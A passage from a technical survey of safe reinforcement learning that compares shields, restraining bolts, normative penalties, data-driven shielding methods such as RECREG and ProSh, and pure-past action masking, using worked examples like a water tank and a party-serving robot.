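An earlier experiment by a partly overlapping group gave the opposite result. Bloem, Jensen and colleagues trained agents to keep platoons of 2 to 10 cars close together. Some agents had a post-posed shield during and after training, and others had it only after training. The agents that trained with the shield earned less reward at every platoon size, by 22% to 44%. With two cars, they averaged 603, compared with 915 for the agents that got the shield later. Bloem and colleagues note that their controllers reached only local optima and that more experiments are needed to explain the effect.

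The two results may differ because, during training, the agent chose from a list of safe actions in the 2023 experiments, whereas the shield overwrote the agent's choices in the 2020 experiment. Neither paper tests both kinds of shield during training on the same task, so the 2023 results favour training with a shield but do not show that it should act before the agent chooses. Krasowski and colleagues compared both kinds during training on their two balancing tasks, with five learning algorithms. All the methods kept the agents safe, but replacing unsafe actions performed better on average than masking or projection, so a preemptive shield does not always lead to better learning.

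### Action aliasing

Suppose a shield limits a car's acceleration to 1 m/s² by reducing any higher choice to 1. The car accelerates at 1 whether the agent chooses 2 or 3, and the agent can expect the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, meaning that several chosen actions lead to the same executed action. If the best acceleration is 0.5, an agent that currently chooses 3 can't tell that it should choose less, because a small reduction changes nothing. Masking avoids this problem because the environment executes every permitted choice unchanged.

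Aliasing is especially harmful to algorithms that improve a policy in small steps. Actor-critic algorithms train an actor, which chooses an action u in state x, and a critic, which estimates the value q(x, u) of that choice. If the actor's policy π is deterministic and has adjustable parameters θ, the algorithm changes them in the direction of this gradient of the expected return J:

```
∇θ J = E[ ∇θ π(x) · ∇u q(x, u) ]
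```

The last factor measures how the value changes when the action changes slightly. For accelerations above 1, the true value is flat, so this factor is zero and the actor stops improving. When actions have several dimensions, only the part of the gradient perpendicular to the edge of the safe set is zero, so the agent can still learn to move along the edge.

Markgraf and colleagues compare two places for the projection. A safeguard in the environment leaves the learning algorithm unchanged, and the critic evaluates the actions the agent chose. A safeguard in the policy is the last layer of the actor, so the critic evaluates only safe actions and the gradient has to pass through the projection. In the car example, the projection is min(u, 1). The gradient vanishes here too when u is above 1, but this time because the projection's derivative is zero.

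Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two arrangements have the same optimal value. For certain algorithms with random policies, such as A2C (advantage actor-critic), their updates are also identical at every step. For deterministic policies, aliasing does more damage when the safeguard is in the policy. The projection's derivative is exactly zero, whereas a critic in training is an approximation, and its errors may leave a slope where the true value is flat.

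Their experiments with TD3, an algorithm with a deterministic policy, mostly agree. Putting the safeguard in the environment clearly worked better on quadrotor, navigation and building energy management tasks, while putting it in the policy worked slightly better on a pendulum. Several training runs with the safeguard in the policy failed to converge.

A penalty that grows with the size of the correction can restore the missing information. If the penalty is the squared difference between the chosen and executed accelerations, and the executed acceleration is 1, choosing 3 gives a penalty of 4 and choosing 2 gives a penalty of 1, so the agent learns to choose lower accelerations. A constant penalty would not distinguish between the two choices. With a safeguard in the environment, the designer subtracts the penalty from the reward. With a safeguard in the policy, the designer can add the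 penalty to the actor's training objective, but this only moves the choice to the edge of the safe set, which is 1 in the example. Markgraf and colleagues therefore propose a second critic that predicts future penalties and can guide the actor further inside the safe set.

With TD3, at least one of these two remedies for the policy safeguard matched or outperformed the penalised environment safeguard on every task. But training took 3 to 12 times as long because the program had to compute the projection's derivatives. The remedies were less useful where the best policy runs close to danger. In the navigation task, the shortest route passes near obstacles, and every remedy slightly lowered A2C's performance.

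## How does a restraining bolt enforce a rule through reward?

Unlike a shield, which changes which actions reach the environment, a restraining bolt changes only the agent's observations and rewards. It therefore works with any ordinary learning algorithm and never has to find a substitute for an unsafe action. Designers can also use it for rules that no shield can enforce, such as a duty to complete a task. How well the agent follows a rule depends on how the designer divides the rule into formulas and how much reward each formula gives.

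### What a bolt consists of

De Giacomo and colleagues define a restraining bolt as a set of features that the bolt can read from the world, together with a list of pairs (φᵢ, rᵢ). Each φᵢ is a formula in LTLf or LDLf about those features, and rᵢ is the reward for satisfying it. LDLf can state, for example, that a robot has made an even number of deliveries, which LTLf cannot. Each formula translates into a finite automaton that is in an accepting state exactly when the history so far satisfies the formula. After every step, the agent earns:

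```
R(s, a, s′)  +  the sum of rᵢ over all formulas whose automaton is now accepting
```

In one experiment, agents played the video game *Breakout*, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The agents observed the paddle and the ball, while the bolt observed the bricks and rewarded the agents for clearing the columns from left to right. De Giacomo and colleagues attached the same bolt to an agent that could only move the paddle and to one that could also shoot. Both learned to clear the columns in order, but in different ways.

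### The cocktail party, one step at a time

De Giacomo and colleagues give the party robot's rule only in words. One way to write it in LTLf, with drink_g meaning that guest g receives a drink at this step, is:

```
for every guest g:
  G(drink_g → ¬X F drink_g)      no second drink
  G(snack_g → ¬X F snack_g)      no second snack
  G ¬(alcohol_g ∧ minor_g)       no alcohol for minors
  F drink_g ∧ F snack_g          a drink and a snack at some point
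```

The automaton has to track whether each guest has had a drink, a snack, both or neither. For two guests, that takes 16 states plus an error state, and the only accepting state is the one in which both guests have had a drink and a snack. For ten guests, it would take more than a million states.

Suppose the guests are Ann, an adult, and Ben, who is 15. Ann has had a drink and a snack, Ben has had only a snack, and the robot is at Ben's table holding a juice. The robot gets a reward of 1 for any delivery, and the bolt adds 10 for satisfying the rule. When the robot hands Ben the juice, its own sensors show that its hands are empty, and it receives the delivery reward of 1. The bolt's sensors register that Ben has received a soft drink, so the bolt moves its automaton to the accepting state and sends the robot the new state and a reward of 10. The robot learns from the total of 11. If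 it had handed Ben a beer, the automaton would have moved to its error state, and the robot would have received only the 1.

The robot sees the automaton's state only as a label, which doesn't reveal Ben's age or anything else the bolt has read. In the experiments, an episode ended as soon as the automaton accepted or could no longer accept. If episodes continued after acceptance, the bolt would give another reward of 10 at every later step, because the history would still satisfy the rule. Designers can also give the bolt a feature that becomes true only at the end of an episode and make the reward depend on it. After about a minute of training, the simulated robot found a policy that satisfied the rule with two guests and four deliveries to make. The bolt helped by giving part of the reward early, for progress through the automaton.

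### Why ordinary learning is enough

De Giacomo and colleagues prove that a bolt needs no special learning algorithm, because an optimal policy for the product states, with the two rewards added together, is also optimal for the original problem. Their proof requires that, once the agent's state, the automaton's state and the action are known, the bolt's hidden features add nothing to the prediction of what happens next. They assert this rather than list it as an assumption, arguing that the automaton's next state depends only on its current state and the new readings. But the new readings may depend on the old ones. If Ann and Ben keep their seats, as the guests did in the experiment, the robot can learn that beer at the second table leads to the error state. If they swap seats during the evening, the outcome depends on who is sitting there, which neither the robot's state nor the automaton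 records. The robot then faces a partially observable problem, and the result no longer holds.

### What a shield could enforce at the party

A shield could enforce the first three lines of the rule, which are safety specifications. The game is easy to solve because the robot can always hold on to what it is carrying, so every state where the rule is unbroken is a winning state. The shield only has to block any delivery that would break the rule. However, it needs data on who is sitting at the table before the robot delivers, whereas the bolt can get this data afterwards.

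The fourth line is a task without a deadline, which gives a shield nothing to block. The robot can always put off a delivery by one more step without harm, although it must not put it off forever. The list of unsafe states is therefore empty from the start, and the shield allows every action, even if the robot stands in the corner all evening.

A shield can, however, enforce a rule with a deadline, such as "every guest is served within an hour", if the robot can reach everyone in time whatever the guests do. As the hour runs out, the shield would leave the robot fewer and fewer choices until it controlled the remaining deliveries. The same applies to an episode of known length, because its end acts as a deadline.

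A bolt accepts all four lines because it only checks whether the history satisfies the formula, without having to identify which action caused a violation. Every LTLf or LDLf formula has an automaton that can do this check. Suppose the robot has one juice and one beer left, and neither guest has had a drink. Giving Ann the juice breaks none of the three prohibitions, so a shield built from them would permit it, but the robot could then never serve Ben. With a bolt, the robot would lose the reward of 10 if it gave Ann the juice, so it could learn to give her the beer, although the rule doesn't mention how many drinks are left.

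### Rules that the agent cannot keep

Suppose Ben has locked himself in the bathroom and the robot has an hour to serve everyone. Shield synthesis shows that the starting state lies outside the winning region, so the designer learns before training that no shield exists. The same happens if Ben might lock himself in, because the algorithm of Alshiekh and colleagues treats the environment as an opponent. The designer then has to weaken the rule or find a better abstraction that excludes the problem.

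A bolt produces no such warning. Training starts as usual, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest total reward. De Giacomo and colleagues say that the agent conforms "as much as possible", but this depends on how the designer has written the rule. If a single formula requires serving both guests, the automaton can never accept while Ben is in the bathroom. The robot then cannot earn the bolt's reward for full compliance, so the bolt gives it no lasting reason to serve even Ann. If each guest has a separate formula and reward, the robot still earns a reward for serving Ann.

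De Giacomo and colleagues accept that a designer may write a rule that the agent cannot follow, since the designer can write any formula about any features. To check whether the optimal policy keeps the rule, the designer has to model how the agent's actions affect the bolt's features, which the bolt was meant to make unnecessary.

### When rewarding compliance encourages delay

A rule that only forbids something is satisfied from the first step. A bolt that gives reward whenever the history satisfies its formula will therefore reward an agent for doing nothing, and the agent collects more reward by making the episode last longer. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, observed agents getting stuck in cycles for this reason.

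They illustrate the problem with a merchant who collects wood and ore and carries them to a market. Each resource earns 50 points on collection and 100 at the market. The rule forbids taking wood, and the bolt pays r for every step without a violation. At the start of the example, bandits are attacking the merchant, who can fight them off and move on, or keep attempting an escape that always fails. After 15 attempts, the episode ends with a loss of 50 points. Neufeld and colleagues compare the values of three policies:

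```
obey, deliver ore only:       50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹)
take the wood as well:        50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − rγ⁴
stay among the bandits:       r(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) − 50γ¹⁵
```

At γ = 0.9, no reward r makes obeying the best choice, because obeying beats taking the wood only if r is above 103.1 and beats staying among the bandits only if r is below 60.0.

The second value assumes that the merchant loses the bolt's reward for only one step if it takes the wood. But in the automaton for "never take wood", a violation is permanent, so the merchant would lose the reward for all remaining steps. A reward of about 22 would then be enough to deter it. Even then, if the merchant loses nothing from failed escapes until the fifteenth, it gains by wasting a step on one whenever r is above about 21.6, so no value of r makes it both obey and hurry.

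A bolt that gives the reward only once, at the end of the episode, would remove the incentive to stall. But the merchant would lose that reward after one violation, so it would then have no reason to avoid a second.

### Penalties, exceptions and second-best duties

Neufeld and colleagues' solution, the normative restraining bolt, subtracts reward for each violation and gives none for compliance. They designed it for social, legal and ethical norms, which people sometimes break and which often have exceptions. Each formula describes a violation, such as F(at_tree ∧ extract) for taking wood. Its automaton would normally stay in the accepting state forever after the first violation, so the bolt resets it in order to penalize each violation separately. For most norms, the automaton returns to the starting state. For a duty to maintain something until a deadline, it returns to the state just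 before the violation, because the duty still applies.

An exception to a rule is a second formula whose reward cancels the penalty. In one test, the merchant lost 100 points for taking wood but gained 100 if it was carrying none at the time, and it took wood exactly once.

Separate penalties also let the designer specify what the agent should do after breaking a norm, which philosophers call a contrary-to-duty obligation. The merchant was supposed to avoid dangerous areas and, if bandits attacked it in one, surrender its goods rather than fight. If a single formula joined these two norms, entering a dangerous area would permanently violate it, and fighting would add no further penalty. Neufeld and colleagues instead set a penalty of 5 points for entering and 120 for failing to surrender. They forced the merchant through one dangerous area, where it surrendered its goods, and it then avoided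 a second area that it could have entered for more resources. No shield could enforce "never enter a dangerous area" in this game, because the merchant cannot avoid the first one.

All the duties in these tests are safety specifications, including the duty to reach the market, which has a deadline of sunset. In this form, normative bolts do not support the open-ended goals that the original bolt accepts.

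### Choosing the penalties when norms conflict

Neufeld and colleagues found the penalties of 5 and 120 by trial and error. A year later, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) gave a way to calculate them. It uses multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), in which the agent has several reward functions instead of one. Each norm has its own reward function, which gives −1 for every violation, and the designer ranks the norms instead of setting penalties. The goal is a policy that violates the top-ranked norm as little as possible and, among those policies, violates the second as little as possible, and so on down the ranking.

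The method first computes every policy that would be optimal under some combination of penalties and picks the one that best fits the ranking. It then uses linear programming to find the penalties with the smallest sum that make this policy better than all the others. For example, in a simplified version of the merchant's choice, reaching the market by sunset ranks above avoiding danger, and every route to the market passes through at least one dangerous area.

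| Policy | Misses sunset | Dangerous areas entered | Ordinary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer route to market | 0 | 1 | 60 |
| Richer route to market | 0 | 2 | 130 |
| Stay near home | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Under the ranking, the merchant should take the safer route. For this route to be worth more than the richer one, the penalty for danger must exceed 70, the difference in their ordinary rewards. The safer route also incurs this penalty, so it is then worth less than 60 − 70 = −10. The penalty for missing sunset must therefore exceed 10, or the merchant will stay at home. With penalties of 71 for danger and 12 for missing sunset, the safer route is worth −11 and the other two options −12. The lower-ranked norm, avoiding danger, has the larger penalty because the merchant gains more by breaking it.

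The real calculation had the same pattern, with a penalty of 15.5 for missing the sunset deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The trained merchant crossed the one dangerous area it could not avoid and kept out of the other. For the duty to surrender goods, the method gave penalties of 2.9 and 67.7, so the earlier values of 5 and 120 were nearly twice as high as necessary.

Neufeld and colleagues prove that a policy matching the ranking always exists, and that every policy optimal under the calculated penalties matches it. This settles how large the rewards must be, which De Giacomo and colleagues had left open. But the result applies to optimal policies, and an agent may not have learned one. It also measures violations by their discounted number, so a late violation counts for less than an early one. The lowest achievable number may still be above zero.

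The calculation also makes the bolt much less simple. It uses an extended form of value iteration, a planning method that normally requires the environment's transition probabilities. The number of policies to compare can grow exponentially with the number of product states. For the two conflicting norms in this small game, the calculation took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory. The results remain useful if the norms change, because the agent learns a separate value function for each norm. The designer can suspend a norm by setting its weight to zero, and at most has to repeat the linear programming.

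### Searching for penalties in larger environments

A strict ranking of norms can also be too restrictive. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose top norm is to avoid collisions. Every trip carries some risk of a collision and staying in the garage carries none, so the car never leaves.

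They therefore score policies by a weighted sum in which each rank counts b times as much as the one below it, so a large improvement on a lower norm can make up for a small loss on a higher one. In most of their experiments b was 10, so a policy scored higher if it lost one percentage point of compliance with one norm but gained more than ten on the norm below. To find penalties, they tried 100 combinations for each set of norms, trained five agents with each, and kept the combination with the best score. This search requires no model of the environment, but it doesn't prove that the penalties are sufficient.

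One test of the method used neural-network agents playing *Pac-Man*, a maze game in which the player can eat ghosts for extra points. One norm forbade eating ghosts, but a higher-ranked norm required eating one before the score reached 100, so the best an agent could do was eat exactly one ghost per game. Agents trained with PPO came close, eating 1.03 ghosts per game on average and breaking the higher norm in 3.6% of games. Agents trained with deep Q-learning under the same penalties, which the search had tuned for PPO, ate only 0.09 ghosts per game and broke the higher norm in 41% of games.

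When deep Q-learning agents had to learn from screen images, they could follow each of the two norms separately, but training failed when the norms conflicted. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this to the delay between cause and penalty. An agent that eats a ghost is penalized immediately, but an agent that avoids ghosts is penalized only when its score reaches 100, and by then it is hard to learn which earlier decision was the mistake.

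## What must a shield know about its environment?

A shield has to predict violations, whereas a restraining bolt only has to recognise them. The proof that a shield prevents violations relies on an abstraction of the environment, which someone must supply before training begins. If nobody knows the environment well enough to write one, a method can estimate the missing knowledge from data, but the guarantee is then weaker or takes effect later.

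### What makes an abstraction valid

Alshiekh and colleagues define validity by comparing the abstraction with everything that the real environment can do. With f as the observer function that turns a state into a label, the condition is:

```
For every sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … that the real MDP can produce,
the abstraction reads f(s₀), a₀, f(s₁), a₁, … without entering its error state.
```

The model must permit everything the real environment can do, but it may also permit behaviour that never occurs. The designer can therefore leave out even a feature that affects safety, as long as the model allows for all its effects. For example, if the inflow into the hot water tank depends on the pressure in the supply pipe, the model doesn't need to include the pressure, because it already permits every inflow between 1 and 2 litres a second. For the same reason, an abstraction can be finite even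 if the real environment has infinitely many states.

One of Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments shows how coarse a model can be. An agent steered a simulated car around a block and observed the car's exact position and heading. The shield had to keep the car from hitting walls, but its only input was which sides of the car were less than 60 pixels from a wall. The car moved 3 pixels per step and could turn by up to 7.5 degrees. A car heading straight for a wall could therefore turn parallel to it in 12 steps, getting only about 24 pixels closer.

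A shield's model needs only enough detail to show which actions are dangerous, and the agent learns the rest. Methods that compute a complete controller from a model need a much more detailed one, because the controller has to perform the whole task well.

### Two ways to get the tank wrong

Suppose the designer assumes that at most 2 litres a second flow into the tank, but the real inflow can reach 3. The shield allows the agent to open the valve at 93 litres. If nobody draws water, the level rises to 96, 99 and 102 litres, and the tank overflows before the valve has been open for its three seconds.

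The shield doesn't help once the error becomes visible. The model permits at most 95 litres after the first second, so the reading of 96 contradicts it, and from then on the shield allows every command. The agent could leave the valve open or close it early, which would break the three-second rule but might save the tank. With the correct limit of 3 litres a second, the shield would have blocked opening the valve above 90 litres.

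The error can also stay hidden for a long time. If 3 litres flow in and 1 litre flows out, the level rises by 2, which the model permits. If people always draw water while the tank fills, the changes in level might stay consistent with the model until the tank overflows.

Now suppose the designer assumes an inflow of up to 5 litres a second. The shield then forbids opening the valve above 84 litres, because from 85 the level could reach 100 within three seconds. This keeps the tank safe, but it also stops the agent from opening the valve between 85 and 93 litres, where doing so is harmless. Every reading will be consistent with this model, so the designer won't discover the mistake by watching the tank. If the designer assumes an inflow of 33 litres a second, no shield exists. Even from 1 litre, the level could reach 100 within three seconds, so the agent could never safely open the valve,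 and with the valve closed the tank could run dry.

A cautious designer will set wide limits on what the environment model permits, because limits that are too narrow endanger the tank, while limits that are too wide only reduce performance. Goodall and Belardinelli note that designers often build abstractions from a pessimistic view of the environment. They conclude that classical shields are reasonable only for known environments or simple rules.

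### What a bolt needs instead

A restraining bolt for the tank needs only a level gauge and a record of the valve commands, not the flow rates. But the agent has to overflow the tank, probably many times, before it learns when to keep the valve closed, so the designer will want to train it in a simulator, as De Giacomo and colleagues did with their party robot. A simulator is also a model of the environment. It has to produce realistic outcomes at realistic frequencies, but nobody has to work out the worst case in advance.

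A simulator can be wrong in the same way as an abstraction. If the simulated inflow never exceeds 2 litres a second, the agent can learn that opening the valve at 93 litres is harmless. The real tank may then overflow, and the bolt will register the violation only afterwards.

### Replacing the known model with data

Three recent methods can work without a complete model. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) estimates transition probabilities from samples and builds a shield that allows for errors in these estimates. RECREG (Goodall and Belardinelli) has one mode that uses known transition probabilities and two that learn about danger during training. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a learned estimate of future costs. All three allow a limited amount of risk or cost, so none guarantees that the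 agent will never break a rule.

| Method | What it assumes | What it guarantees | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust shielding | Samples of every action in every abstract state, and either a list of possible transitions or their minimum probability | With a chosen confidence, a limit on the probability of a violation | The first training step after the shield is built |
| RECREG, exact | Known transition probabilities | A limit on the probability of a violation | The first training step |
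| RECREG, model-based | Every danger shows within a fixed number of steps | The same limit, with high confidence | After enough visits to every state and action |
| RECREG, model-free | The same, with endless visits to every state and action | The same limit | Only in the long run |
| ProSh | A learned cost estimate with a small worst-case error | A limit on expected cost, plus an allowance for that error | The first training step, but the allowance may be large at first |

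### Robust shielding

The method starts with a simulator that can try any action in any state but needs to simulate only the features that matter for safety. For each state and action, a program counts how often each next state occurs and computes a confidence interval for its probability. The result is a robust MDP, which has a set of possible probabilities for each transition instead of a single value. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues treat it as a game in which an adversary chooses the worst probabilities that the intervals permit.

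The shield keeps track of a budget y, which is the probability of a violation that the agent may still incur. The agent chooses an action and assigns a budget v(s′) to each possible next state s′. This budget must be at least β(s′), an upper bound on the risk that remains from s′ if the agent plays as safely as possible against the adversary. The agent may also choose at random between several such options. The shield allows a choice if:

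```
average over the agent's random choice of
    [ the worst case, over the permitted probabilities μ, of Σ μ(s′) · v(s′) ]  ≤  y
```

Suppose that opening a valve could cause a surge, after which even the most careful agent has a 50% chance of an overflow, and that the agent's risk budget is 5%. In 20 simulated openings, no surge occurs. A shield that used only the observed frequency would estimate the probability of a surge as zero and allow the action. A shield that used the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, 17%, would calculate a worst-case risk of 8.4%, which exceeds the budget. It would still let the agent open the valve up to 59% of the time if the agent otherwise chose an action without risk. After 100 openings without a surge, the upper end falls to 3.6% and the worst-case risk to 1.8%, so this shield would allow the action outright.

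A real environment has many transitions, and all their intervals must be right at once. To be 95% confident that 1,000 intervals are all right, the program has to compute each one at 99.995% confidence. This raises the upper limit after 100 openings from 3.6% to about 10%.

No number of samples can prove that a surge is impossible. The designer therefore has to specify either which transitions can occur or a minimum probability for every transition that exists. Suppose this minimum is 1%, and the lower ends of the intervals for the outcomes already seen add up to more than 99%. Any unseen outcome would then have a probability below 1%, so the program can rule it out. The assumed minimum can be wrong, much as the assumed inflow was. A pump that surges once in 10,000 openings violates the 1% minimum, and the learned model may then leave out the surge.

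If the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy that the shield allows keeps the risk within the limit, both during training and afterwards. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that an agent using the shield can earn as much reward, or nearly as much, as the best policy that is safe for all probabilities within the intervals. This second result holds only if the abstraction does not merge histories that could have led to different real states. If it does merge them, the shield remains safe but may block a good policy.

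Tests of the method covered two versions each of a media streaming task, a grid world with bombs and the game *Pac-Man*, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. In a slippery version of *Pac-Man*, small samples left the intervals so wide that no shield could meet the required safety limit. Where a shield existed, it met the limit, and with more samples the agents' rewards came close to those under a shield built from the true probabilities. Agents using shields built from raw sample frequencies often earned high rewards but frequently failed to meet the limit at small and moderate sample sizes.

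Each evaluation covered only 15 episodes, and a policy that breaks the rule in 5% of episodes has a 46% chance of completing 15 without a violation. The experiments are therefore better evidence against using simple frequencies than for the exact safety of the robust shields. That safety claim depends mainly on the proof.

### RECREG

Goodall and Belardinelli train two policies on the product states, a task policy to earn reward and a backup policy to minimise the probability of ever breaking the rule. When the task policy proposes an action, the shield checks how probable a violation would be if the agent took that action and then followed the backup policy forever. If the probability is below that step's threshold εₜ, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the backup policy chooses the action. The thresholds for all steps must add up to no more than the permitted total ε.

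In the exact mode, a program computes the backup policy and these probabilities before training, so the check is right from the first step. Goodall and Belardinelli compared RECREG in this mode with ProbShield, an earlier method that also needs the true probabilities, and RECREG earned more reward on all four tasks. RECREG followed the rule in 95.1% of media streaming episodes, against a target of 96%, while ProbShield reached 98.5% on a grid world with a target of 99%. Both shortfalls are within the reported margin of error.

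However, the proof of the limit includes only the risk of the actions that the task policy takes, and omits the risk that the backup policy may have to take at the start. Suppose an episode has 100 steps and the total limit is 4%, which gives a threshold of 0.04% per step. If the first step carries an unavoidable risk of 3%, the backup policy takes that step. The task policy can then add almost 0.04% at each of the remaining 99 steps, for a total of nearly 7%. The designer can fix this by subtracting the backup policy's risk in the starting state from the total limit before dividing the remainder among the steps.

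The other two modes work without the transition probabilities. They assume that the danger of an action will become apparent within a fixed number of steps H*, just as a car that is too close to a wall to stop will soon hit it. The model-based mode counts the transitions it observes and uses their frequencies to predict the next H* steps. Its guarantee applies once the agent has tried every action in every state often enough.

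"Often enough" can mean a very large number of visits. For a tank with 100 water levels and two commands, the formula in the proof requires about 155 million visits to each combination of level and command, given a horizon of 10 seconds, an error margin of 1% and a 5% chance of wrong estimates. At one command per second, this would take nearly a thousand years. The formula covers the worst case, so far fewer visits may be enough in practice, but the proof would no longer apply.

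The model-free mode learns the probability of a violation within H* steps without estimating the transitions. It updates a table of these probabilities after each step, much as Q-learning updates values. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that, under the usual conditions for such algorithms, the shield's check eventually stops making mistakes, but they don't show how long this takes. Until then, the shield may let dangerous actions through. It also starts the backup policy's cost estimates at zero, as if every action were safe.

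One of these conditions, that the agent try every action in every state infinitely often, is hard to reconcile with a shield that blocks dangerous actions. If an action is wrongly estimated to be dangerous and the shield blocks it from then on, the agent can no longer correct the estimate.

In experiments on small environments, the modes of RECREG met the required safety level in almost all cases, and most of the failures were in the larger ones. These results are averages over the last 100 training episodes, so they measure how safe the agents were by the end of training, not while they were learning.

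Goodall and Belardinelli also built a version for environments too large for tables. It uses DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a neural network model of the environment from images, and tests each proposed action by simulating what might follow. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, one rule required the agent to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The agent earned more reward than the alternatives and had a low violation rate. A formal guarantee for this version would require the learned model to be accurate enough.

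### ProSh

ProSh limits the expected discounted cost, as in a constrained MDP, rather than the probability of breaking a temporal rule. In an example by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, the agent may incur an expected cost of at most 0.5. The best policy chooses a risky action or a safe one with equal probability, which gives an expected cost of 0.5 and an expected reward of 0.5. A classical shield would block the risky action, so the agent would lose this reward.

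To find such policies, ProSh adds the remaining cost budget to the agent's state. A backup critic estimates the lowest expected cost that the agent can still achieve after each action. The agent proposes a probability and a budget for each action, and the shield raises any budget that is below the critic's estimate. If the average budget then exceeds the remaining budget, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost, with just enough probability to bring the average back down to the remaining budget. If even that action's estimated cost exceeds the remaining budget, the agent takes that action.

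The critic needs no model of the environment, but it may be wrong. If its largest error for any state and action is Δ, the cost discount factor is γ and the starting budget is x₀, the guarantee is:

```
expected discounted cost  ≤  x₀ + 2Δ / (1 − γ)
```

With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 adds 20 to the limit, so with a budget of 10 the guarantee permits an expected cost of up to 30. The designer can compensate by starting with a smaller budget, but choosing how much smaller requires knowing Δ, which depends on the true costs that the critic is trying to estimate. The formula applies from the first training step, but the limit it gives is loose while the critic is still inaccurate.

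The allowance is especially awkward for rare disasters. If each overflow costs 1 and the designer wants to limit the expected cost to about 0.01, the critic's error must be below 0.00005 just to keep the allowance alone within 0.01. ProSh suits small costs that the agent may incur occasionally better.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested ProSh with simulated robots on six tasks, using three training runs for each. On two tasks with a speed limit, ProSh stayed within the cost limit throughout training. On two tasks in which the robot had to circle inside a boundary, ProSh stayed within the cost limit after a few steps. On the other two, in which the robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, ProSh's average cost stayed below the limit, but the variation between runs extended above it. The researchers class ProSh as unsafe on one of these two tasks, where the only safer method, PPO-Saute,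 earned very little reward. They also prove that ProSh can find the best policy within the cost limit, but only in deterministic environments, where each action has a single possible outcome.

### When the shield cannot see the full state

A valid abstraction is of little use if the shield can't determine which state the environment is in, for example because a gauge is coarse or an obstacle blocks a camera's view. According to Goodall and Belardinelli, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, AAAI 2023) shows that safety can still be guaranteed in such settings, including in deep reinforcement learning, if the possible transitions are known, even if their probabilities are not.

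The structure helps because a shield can use it to work out every state the environment could be in. Suppose the tank's gauge shows only a five-litre range, such as 90 to 94. The original shield would let the agent open a closed valve at 93 litres but not at 94.

If the valve is closed and the reading has just dropped from "95 to 99" to "90 to 94", the level must be 94. It stays at 94 as long as nobody draws water, so the shield has to block "open" until the reading drops again.

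If the reading instead rose from "85 to 89" while the valve was open, the level at that moment was 90 or 91. If the agent then closes the valve and waits three seconds, the level can't be above 91, and opening the valve again is safe. The gauge may show the same range in both cases, but whether opening the valve is known to be safe depends on the earlier readings and valve actions.

There must be a single command that is safe in every possible state, not just a safe command for each one. Suppose the shield knows only that the tank holds either 1 litre or 95 litres and that the valve is closed and free to switch. The agent would have to open the valve at 1 litre and keep it closed at 95 litres, so no single command is safe. Computing a shield for such a tank requires solving the safety game on sets of possible states instead of single states. This can make the game exponentially larger, although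 many of these sets may never occur.

Sometimes the designer can avoid the problem by giving the shield better sensors than the agent has, as Alshiekh and colleagues did in *Seaquest*. This is easy in a video game but may be impossible for a robot whose camera is its only source of information.

### Is some model unavoidable?

Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their approach is that it needs "some approximate model of when which action is unsafe." They argue that this is unavoidable if the permitted actions depend on the environment's state, because without such a model there would be no way to know which actions are permitted.

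The argument is convincing if the shield must give an absolute guarantee from the first training step. Suppose two tanks have produced the same readings so far, but the inflow never exceeds 2 litres a second in the first and can reach 3 in the second. Without knowledge beyond these readings, a shield has to treat both tanks alike. If it lets the agent open the valve at 93 litres, the second tank may overflow, and if it doesn't, it restricts the agent unnecessarily on the first.

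The newer methods are consistent with this argument. Robust shielding offers a guarantee from the first training step, but only because a simulator has already supplied the data and the designer has ruled out unknown transitions. RECREG's model-free mode and ProSh need no transition probabilities, but they learn which actions are dangerous, and what they learn is an approximate model in Alshiekh and colleagues' broad sense. With these methods, nobody has to write the model by hand if a weaker or later guarantee is acceptable.

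The argument also requires that the permitted actions depend on the environment's state. Under the three-second rule, whether the tank's valve may switch depends only on the agent's earlier commands. The six valve states of the rule's automaton are enough to enforce it, and keeping the current setting is always permitted. The designer needs the flow rates only for the limits on the water level. For a rule like the valve rule, a mask that checks the history so far can do the same job as a shield without a model of the water.

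## Can unsafe actions be blocked without a model of the environment?

Pure-past action masking (PPAM) is a general method for blocking actions based on the history so far. The designer writes one formula about the past for each action, and the agent may choose an action only when its formula is true. The designer does not need to build an abstraction of the environment or solve a game.

Varricchione and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 as "preemptive restraining bolts" and renamed it in their 2024 paper. Like a restraining bolt, a mask has its own sensors, which can detect things the agent doesn't observe. But it blocks actions, as a preemptive shield does, and leaves the reward unchanged.

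### Formulas about the past

The formulas use pure-past linear temporal logic (PPLTL), which looks back from the present step instead of forward. It adds two operators to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not":

```
Y φ      ("yesterday")   φ was true one step ago
φ S ψ    ("since")       ψ was true at some step, now or earlier,
                         and φ has been true at every step after it
```

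Other operators are abbreviations. "Once φ", for example, means "true S φ", so φ is true now or was true at some earlier step. If a robot may give Ann only one drink, the condition for serving her is "not once served_drink_Ann". For the tank, the agent may open a closed valve if "closed", "Y closed" and "YY closed" are all true, which means the valve has been closed for three steps.

The history grows with every step, but the mask doesn't have to store it. Varricchione and colleagues show that the current readings, together with the truth values of all subformulas one step ago, are enough to evaluate every formula:

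```
(Y φ) now     =   φ one step ago
(φ S ψ) now   =   ψ now, or (φ now and (φ S ψ) one step ago)
```

Suppose the valve has been open for a long time and the agent closes it. The stored values then change as follows.

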